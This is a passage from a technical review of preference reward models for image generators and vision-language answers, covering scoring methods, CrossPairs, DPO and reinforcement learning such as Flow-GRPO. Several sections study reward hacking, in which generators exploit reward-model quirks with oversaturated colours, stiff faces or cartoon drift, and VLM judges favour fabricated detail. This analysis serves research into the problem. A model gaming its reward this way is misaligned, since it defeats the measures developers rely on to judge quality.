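PickScore and the Human Preference Score start from CLIP, which converts the image and the prompt separately into vectors (lists of numbers) and measures how closely the vectors' directions match. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model trained to match images with text. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes these scorers as needing little compute to run but limited by what the original model can represent.

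One such limit is difficulty with word order. Su and colleagues used Winoground, a test in which two captions use the same words in a different order and only one fits the image. PickScore scored the right caption higher 54.6% of the time and ImageReward 56.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. These models may have trouble telling a red cup beside a blue book from a blue cup beside a red book.

In HPSv3, a vision-language model (VLM) processes the image and prompt together, and a small network called a scoring head turns the VLM's internal numbers into a score. VLMs are good at matching images with captions, but Su and colleagues found that preference training erodes this ability. Across their tests of composition, position and counting, HPSv3 was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary VLM that they identify as its starting point.

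The size of this drop is uncertain for two reasons. Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL for the comparison, whereas Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 on the older Qwen2-VL, so it isn't strictly a before-and-after test. The tests also compare scores for two captions of one image, but HPSv3 learned from pairs of images that share a prompt. The arbitrary shift between prompts could cause some of the errors, though it is probably small when two captions differ by only a word. The drop itself looks real, because Su and colleagues saw it again when they trained a smaller VLM themselves, even when they changed only its last four layers.

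To fix this, they added pairs that share an image but differ in the caption, such as a photograph of three dogs with one caption that gives the right number and another that is off by one. These pairs made up about a quarter of the training data. The reward model matched people's choices on 66.3% of ImageRewardDB's test pairs, close to HPSv3's 66.8%, and did much better on the visual tests. The two kinds of pair also complement each other mathematically. Ordinary pairs compare images for the same prompt, so all of a prompt's scores could rise or fall by the same amount without affecting the comparisons. The new pairs limit this by linking different prompts, though on their own they would allow the same kind of shift for each image.

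### A checklist of questions

A scoring head gives no reason for its number. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, built a score from the answers to about 60 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are the colors bright?" and "Is the main subject prominent?" Annotators provided 3 million answers for 48,000 images, and the researchers trained a VLM to give the same answers. The score adds up the weights of the questions that get a "yes":

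$$R=\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[A_i=\text{yes}]$$

The researchers learned the weights from 44,000 preference pairs using logistic regression. This uses the Bradley–Terry loss again, but training can change only the weights. Some weights came out negative because the answers overlap, so they repeatedly set those weights to zero and refitted the rest. The method needs little preference data because it has so few weights to learn, and accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 pairs.

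The preprint *VisionReward* (2024) lists the weights for images. The question of whether the image shows what the prompt describes has a weight of 2.354, more than all the others combined. The next largest weight, 0.583, is for "Is the image not empty?" Twenty-seven questions have a weight of zero, including both questions about whether a face is beautiful.

Other qualities can together outweigh following the prompt. A separate model, VQAScore, scores the prompt question using the probability of an answer instead of a plain yes or no, so two pictures for the same prompt may differ by much less than a full "yes". Suppose VQAScore gives 0.8 to the accurate picture, which has two cups, and 0.6 to one with three. The accurate picture gains only 0.47 points from that difference. The three-cup picture could gain 0.54 by having a prominent subject, not being monotonous and having bright colours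 that are neither dark nor ugly, so it would win. The answers to the prompt question also had a correlation of only 0.297 with people's preferences, barely above the 0.284 for "Does the image avoid being blurry?", which has a weight of 0.065.

The separate answers show where the reward model is weak. The VLM answered "Are the human hands essentially correct?" correctly only 26% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and a single overall score would have hidden that. Even with separate answers, VisionReward is still nearly as accurate as the second Human Preference Score, matching people's choices on 81.7% of HPDv2's test pairs compared with 83.3%.

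Separate scores can also show a trade-off that the total hides. When Xu, Huang and colleagues trained a video generator on pairs chosen by total score, the total rose from 4.30 to 4.52, but the score for matching the prompt fell from 1.73 to 1.70. When they instead used only pairs in which one video was at least as good as the other in every dimension, the total rose to 4.57 and the prompt score to 1.77. They used VisionReward both to choose the training pairs and to score the results, so the balance improved by VisionReward's measure but not necessarily by people's.

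### Scores from inside an image generator

An image generator has to represent objects, layout and lighting to draw a picture, so those representations might also help to judge one. Yang and colleagues tested this by turning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into a reward model, DiT-Reward. They compress a finished image into a latent, the numerical form the generator works with, and add a tiny amount of noise because the generator learned from noisy latents. They pass the noisy latent and the prompt through the generator, take the internal numbers from 4 of its 38 layers, and average them within each layer over all positions in the image. A small network converts these averages into a score, and training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

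DiT-Reward matched 72.3% of people's choices on HPDv3 even when the generator's weights were frozen and only the small network was trained. The generator evidently already contained much of the information needed to predict preferences. This information was easiest to read from the middle and later layers, where a single layer gave up to 72.0% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for the first layer. Training the whole model raised accuracy to 77.6%, slightly above the 76.9% reached by HPSv3, which was trained on the same mixture of data. DiT-Reward was also slightly ahead of HPSv3 on the other three test sets.

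Yang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a copy of the same generator, and had GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rate the images out of 10 throughout training. Images from the copy trained with DiT-Reward got higher overall ratings than those from the HPSv3 copy, averaging 7.41 against 7.18 from GPT-5 and 7.02 against 6.61 from Gemini. The gains were in realism, detail and visual quality. HPSv3 was ahead by about 0.1 points on matching the prompt, mostly later in training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generator inside DiT-Reward gives it a better sense of structure, while the VLM inside HPSv3 is better at following text. If so, DiT-Reward might favour the more convincing cups and HPSv3 the right number of them. Both judges were models, so it is unclear whether people would notice these differences.

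DiT-Reward can also score the latents of a generator in training without first turning them into finished pictures, if the generator uses the same kind of latent. This takes 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3. DiT-Reward takes 154 milliseconds when it starts from a finished picture.

Liu, Yang and colleagues had built a similar reward model from the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but trained it on images ranging from noise-free to almost pure noise. It's harder to judge a picture through heavy noise, so their formula makes the prediction less certain as noise increases. It replaces the sigmoid with the Thurstone model, which assumes that each judgement contains a Gaussian error. With their settings, a score gap of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring image a 76% chance of being preferred when the images are clean, and about 52% when they are pure noise. HPSv3 learns each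 image's uncertainty, whereas these researchers set it according to the noise level. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) takes the idea further by predicting the final picture's score early in the noise removal.

### The probability of "yes"

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, argue that a scoring head wastes much of what a VLM has learned, because VLMs are trained to predict the next word and not to output a score. Their reward model reads the prompt, two images and a set of criteria, such as whether the objects and style match the prompt. It then answers whether the second image is better than the first. The score is the probability that its next word is "yes":

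$$r = P(\text{"yes"} \mid x_1, x_2, \text{prompt}, \text{instructions})$$

The first image, $x_1$, is a reference chosen before training starts. The generator makes up to 16 images for each prompt, and the reward model compares them in pairs to find the best. During training, the reward for each new image, $x_2$, depends on how likely it is to beat that reference. In Bradley–Terry terms, a "yes" probability of 0.69 means the new image scores 0.8 points above the reference. The reference gives each prompt a baseline, but some references are better than others, so scores for different prompts still aren't strictly comparable. Because the reward model processes both images together, it can also represent the circular preferences that no set of separate scores can fit.

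Wu and colleagues trained reward models with between 1 and 26 billion parameters. They used each one to train two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, with ReFL, a method that directly adjusts the generator to raise the score the reward model gives its images. They also used the reward models to select the most promising attempts while Seedream was making an image, which required no further training. People then checked whether images for 240 prompts contained the elements the prompts asked for, with a maximum score of 100.

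| | No reward model | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, trained | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream 3.0, trained | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| Seedream 3.0, selection only | 74.1 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Reward model accuracy on outside data (%) | – | 69.1 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 80.9 |

Larger reward models clearly helped Seedream, and the improvement is more convincing because people did the scoring. For FLUX.1-dev, the smallest reward model already produced more than half of the gain, and the differences between the larger ones are small for a test with 240 prompts. A cut-down version of Seedream also gained less than the full one when the reward model grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters. A weaker generator may not be able to make full use of a better reward model.

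The "yes" output accounts for little of this. In the 8-billion-parameter reward model, replacing the scoring head with a "yes" probability for a single image raised the score from 70.8 to 71.6 for FLUX.1-dev and from 80.7 to 81.0 for Seedream. Adding a reference image raised the scores further, to 73.0 and 81.6. Training the reward model to write reasons for its choices raised the Seedream score to 83.6. Using the two worst of 16 images as references, instead of the two best, lowered that score to 80.6.

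Su and colleagues also compared the two kinds of output, using a small VLM and no reference image. The "yes" version kept more of the VLM's visual understanding but was about 2 percentage points worse at predicting preferences. This may be partly because their formula puts the difference between two "yes" probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss. That difference can't exceed 1, so the predicted chance of a choice can't exceed 0.73, however obvious the choice is. Wu and colleagues' main version avoids this limit because it uses the "yes" probability directly as the predicted chance.

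### Do large reward models resist hacking?

Wu and colleagues also claim that their large reward models resist reward hacking. Their evidence is that the 26-billion-parameter model still gave varied scores late in training, while scores from the 1- and 2-billion-parameter models settled into a narrow range. They interpret a narrow range as a sign that the generator has found one kind of high-scoring image and keeps producing it.

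The variance of the scores is a reasonable warning sign of hacking, but it doesn't measure hacking directly. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines hacking by how people judge the images, and the variance contains no human judgement. *GARDO* (2025) treats avoiding hacking and preserving diversity as separate goals. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists lost diversity as one symptom, alongside distorted images and poorer composition or prompt matching.

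The variance of the scores isn't a reliable measure of diversity. Wu and colleagues calculated it over windows of 1,000 training iterations, which would normally cover many prompts. A generator could draw nearly the same picture every time for each prompt and still get varied scores, because it does better on some prompts than on others. Variance can also fall when the generator has really improved. A "yes" probability can't go above 1, so if nearly every image beats its reference, the scores bunch together near the top.

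Wu and colleagues compare a "yes" score with one from a scoring head at the same size and find that the "yes" score has more variance. This comparison also has a problem with units, because doubling every score from the scoring head would quadruple its variance without changing any image. The raw variances therefore can't show which design resists hacking better.

The human ratings are better evidence. With the largest reward model, people found more of the requested elements in the pictures, whereas they would have found fewer if the generator had gained its high scores by ignoring the prompt. But those ratings cover only how well a picture matches the prompt. A picture could contain exactly two red cups and a blue book and still have garish colours or a strange texture that the reward model scores highly.

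Other work gives some reason for doubt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that generators exploited a wide range of rewards, and Yang and colleagues saw hacking even with their two large reward models, HPSv3 (about 7 billion parameters) and DiT-Reward (about 8 billion). Visible faults appeared at a similar stage of training with each. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, and invented details accumulated. Training with HPSv3 made colours and contrast too strong, while training with DiT-Reward produced muted colours and unrequested faces. DiT-Reward's score kept rising after the ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini had peaked.

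Those two models show that billions of parameters aren't enough on their own to prevent hacking. They don't refute the claim about RewardDance, because both use scoring heads and are much smaller than 26 billion parameters. A direct test would have people rate the overall quality of images from several stages of training, for each size of reward model, and check whether those ratings keep rising with the score.

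## Can one reward model judge both images and text?

The reward models described so far judge images made from prompts. Developers also need reward models to judge the answers VLMs write about images. Both jobs involve checking a picture against text, so developers might train one reward model for both.

### Judging a picture and judging an answer

Suppose a photograph shows two red cups to the left of a blue book, and a user asks how many cups there are. One VLM answers, "Two." Another answers, "There are three red cups on the table, set beside a blue book as if for a quiet morning of reading." The first answer is better because it's correct, even though the second is more pleasant to read. With generated images, it's less clear whether an accurate image is better than a more beautiful but less accurate one, because beauty is part of what people want from a picture.

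Mistakes in images and text also require different checks. An extra cup in a generated picture is visible in the picture itself, but a false sentence about a photograph can read as smoothly as a true one, so a reward model can only catch it reliably by checking the photograph. Researchers call such unsupported claims hallucinations.

### Reward models for written answers

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues built an early reward model of this kind for LLaVA, a VLM. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons of answers. Annotators had to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and consider helpfulness only to break ties. The reward model started from the VLM it would judge and learned from the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

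In early experiments, this reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, which Sun and colleagues attributed to weaknesses in the VLM it came from. They therefore gave it extra facts, such as five existing captions of each image, during its training and when it scored answers. They also deducted points for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. Reinforcement learning had made answers longer, and longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations, so they deducted points for length too. On a new test of 96 questions designed to catch hallucinations, the trained VLM scored 60% higher than other models.

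Its answers still had problems. When asked where a photograph was taken, it named a particular Houston airport and said that a large sign gave the airport's name. According to the reference answer, the sign's slogan was "Welcome to Houston, Texas", which doesn't identify the airport. Sun and colleagues present the model's answer as an example of greater helpfulness.

Later reward models learned from far more data. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attached a small scoring head to a VLM with 7 billion parameters and trained it on 2.8 million preference pairs. On VL-RewardBench, a test in which a model picks the better of two answers about an image, BaseReward was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports 73.1% for a newer reward model of the same size. The model with the higher score may not be more useful, since *Unsupervised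 Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that accuracy on such a test didn't predict how much a reward model improved best-of-n selection.

Some of BaseReward's training pairs contain no images. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on text-only pairs from a dataset called Olmo-2 and another on 2 million pairs with images. The text-only model did slightly better on Multimodal RewardBench, a broader test than VL-RewardBench, scoring 71.4% against 69.8%. Text-only data contains a lot of material on mathematics and safety, which Multimodal RewardBench also covers. But the text-only model answered only 57.6% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions correctly, compared with 95.5% for the model trained with images.

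Zhang and colleagues then used BaseReward to train a smaller VLM with reinforcement learning. They compared its scores with a simple rule that gave 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference and 0 for anything else. The rule helped with mathematics but made open conversation worse, while BaseReward did the opposite. The best results came from combining them:

$$R(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches the reference answer}\\ \sigma(r(y)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

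Here $r(y)$ is BaseReward's score for answer $y$, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. A matching answer always gets the highest reward, but a wrong one can come close. An answer that says three cups instead of two would receive a reward of 0.95 if BaseReward gave it a score of 3.

### Why long, false answers can score well

A reward model may predict people's choices well while hardly using the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three datasets of written answers. On average, the models were right on 91.4% of new pairs from their own datasets. When the models were trained and tested without images, accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points. The text alone evidently contained enough clues to guess which answer was labelled better, whether the label came from people or from how the dataset was built.

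The researchers who built one of the datasets made the worse answers by adding false details to good ones. A reward model could therefore learn to mark down off-topic description without checking whether it was true. Such clues don't carry over well to other datasets. On the other two, the reward models trained with images were right only 68.1% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues improved this by training a second reward model on text alone and giving more weight to the pairs that model got wrong, because those pairs require looking at the image. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose to 78.5%.

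Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found a more specific problem when they asked ordinary VLMs to compare two answers. In one example, the question was what a park was called, and the image didn't show the name. One answer said so, and the other made up a name and claimed that it was written on a bench. The VLM chose the made-up name, even though when the researchers asked it the question directly, it correctly said that the name couldn't be determined.

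This happened often. GPT-4o was 59 percentage points more accurate when people preferred the more informative answer than when they preferred the less informative one. Removing the image lowered its overall accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%. The models tested are now fairly old, and newer ones may make better use of the image. But the result suggests that a VLM that can see an error won't necessarily use that ability when it compares answers.

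Correcting for length isn't enough to fix this. When Zou and colleagues equalised the length of the answers, GPT-4o's gap only shrank to 44.6 points. Zhang and colleagues divided each score by the logarithm of the answer's length and saw no improvement. A length correction can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which studied reward models for text, found that some models trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

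Zou and colleagues had the VLM first correct the answers against the image, then compare the originals with the corrected version, which raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. In the cups example, the VLM would change "three" to "two", and the longer answer would then visibly disagree with the corrected version.

### How UnifiedReward handles both tasks

Wang and colleagues trained a single reward model, UnifiedReward, to judge images, videos and written answers about either. They expected training on each task to improve the model at the others, because a model that understands pictures better should also be better at judging whether a generated picture fits its prompt.

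They combined existing datasets into about 236,000 samples. Some samples are preference pairs, and others are scores for a single output.

| What the model judges | Pairs | Single scores |
|---|---|---|
| Images made from prompts | 36,000 | 32,700 |
| Answers about images | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Videos made from prompts | 10,000 | 56,600 |
| Answers about videos | 17,000 | 34,000 |

UnifiedReward gives its judgement as text instead of using a scoring head. The text is either a rating or a sentence such as "image 1 is better than image 2". The model's input includes an instruction that explains the task and is adapted to each dataset's rating scale. For some images, the output also lists which elements of the prompt are present, so the training data can record a missing element, such as a cup, separately from the overall rating.

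The researchers then used UnifiedReward to build new preference pairs in two stages. Suppose a generator makes ten pictures of the cups and the book. UnifiedReward first compares them in five pairs, which gives five winners and five losers. It then rates all ten pictures individually. The winner with the highest rating and the loser with the lowest rating form the new preference pair.

The two stages make up for each other's weaknesses. A poor picture can win its comparison because its opponent was even worse, and the ratings help to filter it out. Ratings alone are coarse because UnifiedReward gives whole numbers, so several pictures may tie. When Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on the resulting pairs, its average PickScore rose from 57.8 to 68.3, compared with 62.9 with comparisons alone and 60.9 with ratings alone.

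This training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from preference pairs without scoring new outputs during training. When the same procedure was used to train a VLM to write better answers, the VLM's score on a hallucination test rose from 3.19 to 4.01.

In another experiment, a generator trained on UnifiedReward's pairs did better than one trained on the original human choices from Pick-a-Pic. This doesn't mean UnifiedReward judges images better than people do, because its pairs contain the best and worst of ten outputs from a model, while the human pairs contain whichever two images a user happened to see. The comparison also used scores from other reward models rather than from people.

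### Do the tasks help each other?

Wang and colleagues trained versions of the reward model on different parts of the data. The VLM they started from was right on only 29.6% of VL-RewardBench's pairs, much worse than guessing. It was right on just 20.1% of the hallucination questions, so it may well have had the same preference for detailed but false answers that Zou and colleagues describe. Training on answers about images raised overall accuracy to 47.4%, adding generated images raised it to 50.4%, and training on all four tasks raised it to 66.1%.

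Accuracy at judging images also improved, but by less. On GenAI-Bench, a test with pairs of generated images, it was 64.0% after training on generated images alone, 65.9% after adding answers about images, and 70.9% with all four tasks.

The full version also saw more data and trained for longer. When the researchers trained the single-task versions for as many steps as UnifiedReward, accuracy rose by only a point or two. This rules out longer training as the explanation, but not more varied examples, because the extra steps only repeated the same samples.

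A different experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Training on 10,000 samples from each of the four tasks gave 58.1% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, compared with 47.4% from training on 50,000 samples from just one task, answers about images. If the rest of the setup was the same, the other tasks must have helped. For generated images, 10,000 samples per task weren't enough to beat the single-task version, but 30,000 were. The mixture needs some care, though. When Wang and colleagues tripled the data for the other three tasks but not for generated videos, accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5% to 69.8%.

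The choice of starting VLM mattered about as much as joint training. Replacing the original VLM with Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM of similar size, raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 66.1% to 77.7%. BaseReward also started from Qwen2.5-VL and reached 82.2%, but it used over ten times as much training data, so the gap doesn't show that a specialised reward model is inherently better.

### What preference training does to visual skills

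The argument for a shared reward model is that both tasks need the same visual skills, such as counting objects and telling left from right. Su and colleagues found that training on preferences between images can weaken these skills. HPSv3 dropped 12.9 points on their visual tests, but this result is hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues report that HPSv3 was trained from a different VLM than the one it was compared with.

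Su and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that gives firmer evidence. They trained one copy of a smaller VLM, Qwen3-2B, on about 120,000 pairs from ImageRewardDB. They trained another copy the same way but added about 37,000 CrossPairs, their name for the pairs described earlier that share an image but differ in the caption.

| Accuracy (%) | Original VLM | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
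|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting people's choices | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Average of eight visual tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Swapped attributes (SugarCrepe) | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Positions (WhatsUp) | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| Spatial relations (CV-Bench) | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| Counting (CV-Bench) | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| Counting up to ten (CountBench) | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Ordinary preference training most harmed the reward model's judgements about position and about which attribute belongs to which object, while its counting hardly changed. In the example of the cups and the book, this training would be more likely to make the model miss that the book was on the wrong side than miss a third cup.

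Some of the drop may come from how the researchers computed the scores. For the original VLM, they used its probability of answering "Yes", but they gave the trained versions a new output layer. That layer may miss information that the VLM still contains. The effect on a generator trained on the score would be much the same as if the VLM had lost that information.

Training with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, didn't solve the problem. Su and colleagues found that the resulting model kept slightly more visual skill but predicted people's choices less well. They also averaged the weights of the original and trained models in different proportions. None of the mixtures predicted choices better than the trained model, and their visual accuracy was lower than a simple average of the two models' results would suggest.

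The researchers blame the data, because a reward model can often predict which of two images people chose from looks alone. To see why CrossPairs avoid this, split the score into $a(x)$, the general appeal of image $x$, and $m(x,c)$, how well it matches caption $c$. If $c_w$ is the correct caption and $c_l$ the wrong one, the difference between their scores is:

$$[a(x)+m(x,c_w)]-[a(x)+m(x,c_l)]=m(x,c_w)-m(x,c_l)$$

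When a reward model compares two captions for the same image, it can't use the image's appeal to choose between them. A watercolour of three cups is equally beautiful whether the caption mentions two cups or three, so the model has to learn which caption is true.

This is very close to judging written answers about an image, where the image also stays the same and the text changes. So the result supports Wang and colleagues' idea that learning to judge text can help with judging images. But Su and colleagues used short captions and a scoring head, and didn't test whether CrossPairs would help a reward model that, like UnifiedReward, writes its verdicts.

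CrossPairs brought the average on the visual tests almost back to its original level, but much of the gain came from better counting. Accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial relations fell further, from 78.9% to 74.5%. With a different VLM, SmolVLM2, CrossPairs recovered a little over half of the loss.

The visual tests also have the same form as CrossPairs, which might inflate the method's scores. But accuracy also rose on MJ-Bench, where people judged which of two generated images better matched a prompt. It went from 62.4% to 68.0%, with larger gains for counting and position. The pair format seems to have helped too. When Su and colleagues used the same visual data as ordinary questions and answers, average accuracy on the visual tests was 82.2% instead of 85.3%.

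### Does this lead to better images?

Su and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of up to 50 images for each GenEval prompt. They report an average gain of 4.0% over other reward models, but the lead over the best competitor was 2.1 points with one generator and 2.4 with another. A version trained without CrossPairs did only slightly worse, so much of this gain must have come from something else, such as the choice of VLM.

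CrossPairs made a much bigger difference in reinforcement learning, where the average gain over other reward models was 5.5%. After 50 training iterations with the full reward model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% on GenEval. With the reward model trained without CrossPairs, the generator's accuracy fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to about 39% after 50. One possible reason is that best-of-n only chooses among images the generator already makes, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing the generator towards images that the reward model overrates.

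The researchers deliberately started from settings that produce poor images, with only 10 steps of noise removal and without the usual technique for strengthening the prompt's influence. In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, the same generator scored 63% before any reinforcement learning. The improvement to 61.5% may therefore partly make up for the weak settings, and it is unclear how much CrossPairs would improve a generator running normally. The images' attractiveness hardly changed on an automatic measure, but people didn't rate the images.

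## How does the score change the generator?

The results with CrossPairs suggest that the effect of a score, and of any errors in it, depends on how developers use it. They can select among finished images, build preference pairs, run reinforcement learning, or pass the reward model's gradient directly to the generator. Roughly, each method optimizes the score more strongly than the one before.

### Keeping the best of several images

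In best-of-n selection, the generator makes n images for a prompt and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the prompt asks for two cups, and the generator draws exactly two in one attempt out of five. Ten attempts will then include at least one correct image 89% of the time, and selection succeeds if a correct image gets the highest score.

Xu and colleagues tested this with sets of 9, 25 and 64 images per prompt. ImageReward and several other scorers each selected three images from a set, and three annotators ranked the selections. ImageReward's choices beat random ones 77.1% of the time and beat CLIP's 69.3% of the time. But in sets of eight images, its top choice was people's favourite only about 40% of the time, compared with 27% for CLIP.

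Best-of-n can't make any image more than n times as likely as before, because an image can only be chosen if it is among the n attempts. A larger n raises the risk that the chosen image is one the reward model overrates, but the generator itself doesn't change. The drawback is the extra computation, since the generator has to make n images for every one the user receives.

Training the generator on its own highest-scoring images would avoid this drawback, but it can make the generator worse. Xu and colleagues tried RAFT, which does this repeatedly. People preferred the results to the original generator's images 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting and the limited quality of the generated training images.

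### Preference pairs and DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses rejected images as well as preferred ones. It starts from the goal described earlier, a high average score minus a KL penalty. That goal has an exact solution, in which the ideal generator $p^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each image by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the score gives:

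$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(c)$ is the same for all images of one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two of them. Developers can therefore put the generator's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train it directly on pairs:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w|c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l|c)}\right)$$

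Here $x_w$ is the preferred image and $x_l$ is the rejected one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes DPO as a simpler and more stable way to reach the same goal, because it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

These probabilities are hard to compute for a generator that works by removing noise, since many different paths lead to the same picture. The diffusion version of DPO therefore uses prediction errors instead, as Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-DPO++*, explain. Training adds noise to both images and has the generator and the reference model predict that noise. If $e$ is the squared error of a prediction, the loss becomes:

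$$\Delta=\big[e_\theta(x_w)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)\big]-\big[e_\theta(x_l)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)\big]$$

$$L=-\log\sigma(-\beta T\omega_t\,\Delta)$$

Here $T$ is the number of noise-removal steps, and $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) notes that this involves two simplifications, replacing the loss over a whole path with an upper bound and then approximating the probability of each step.

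Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.20 on both images. Training lowers the generator's error to 0.18 on the preferred image and raises it to 0.21 on the rejected one, so $\Delta$ is −0.03. If the multiplier $\beta T\omega_t$ is 50, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20. But errors of 0.22 and 0.25 would give the same loss, even though the generator would have become worse at reproducing the preferred image. The loss would still fall because the error on the rejected image would have risen by more.

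Developers still use a reward model to make pairs from the generator's own images, as Wang and colleagues did with UnifiedReward. Croitoru and colleagues have a reward model rank several images for each prompt. Training starts with pairs that are far apart in the ranking and moves on to closer ones, where the better image is less obvious. Turning scores into pairs loses the size of the gap between them. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) keeps this information by training on groups of scored images for the same prompt.

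*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compared DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the generator SDXL. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.51 to 0.58 with fine-tuning and to 0.76 with DPO. An automatic aesthetic score stayed at 5.99 with DPO and fell slightly with fine-tuning. These scores come from other models, so they show only that DPO moved the generator toward the preferences in its training pairs, as measured by a separate reward model.

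The pairs can also go out of date. *ToPO* (2026) reports that the usual dataset has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, and *Linear-DPO* (2026) notes that the images came from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. A newer generator trained on these pairs learns to avoid faults it may no longer have. In the Flow-GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues found that DPO did better with pairs from a generator they updated every 40 training steps than with pairs from a fixed generator.

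### What counts as an action

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making its actions more or less likely. For a model that writes text, each action is the next token. For images, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step of noise removal as a decision. The generator starts each step with the prompt, the step number and a noisy picture, and its action is to produce a slightly cleaner picture. It receives a score only after the last step.

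The probability of a single step is easy to compute, because the network predicts the centre of a Gaussian and the sampler draws the next picture from it. The method, called DDPO, adds up the gradients of these step probabilities and multiplies them by the final score:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\right]$$

The formula uses the value of the score $r$ but not its gradient, so any number can serve as the score. Black and colleagues, for example, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images whose JPEG files were small or large. On those two tasks and on an aesthetic score, DDPO did better than repeatedly training on images weighted by their scores, which extends Lee and colleagues' method.

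In another experiment, a VLM described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The original generator never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on those alone would have taught it almost nothing. It improved on them by training on other prompts at the same time. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the prompts didn't specify that style. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data may show such scenes mostly as cartoons, or that the VLM may recognise cartoons more easily, in which case the generator would have been adapting to a quirk of the reward.

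### Adding randomness to a deterministic sampler

Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, use flow matching. The network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy picture, and the sampler follows it. Once the starting noise is fixed, every later step is fixed too, so there are no alternative actions to compare. Flow-GRPO solves this by adding fresh noise at every step:

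$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\,\epsilon$$

Time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a finished picture), so $\Delta t$ is negative. The velocity $v_\theta$ moves the picture as before, and the last term adds random noise $\epsilon$. This noise alone would spoil the picture, so the middle term uses the generator's estimate of the noise already there, $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$, to remove a little more of it than usual. With small enough steps, the two changes balance, and the pictures at each stage have the same distribution as they would without them. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian, so its probability is easy to compute.

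Liu and colleagues found that too little noise slowed learning because the attempts were too similar, while too much ruined the pictures and reduced the reward to zero. They also made training more than four times as fast by generating each picture in 10 steps instead of 40. The 10-step pictures had blurred details and shifted colours, but training depends only on which pictures are better than others. The trained generator still uses 40 steps when it makes pictures for users.

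### One group-relative update

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, compares several images for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the image's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

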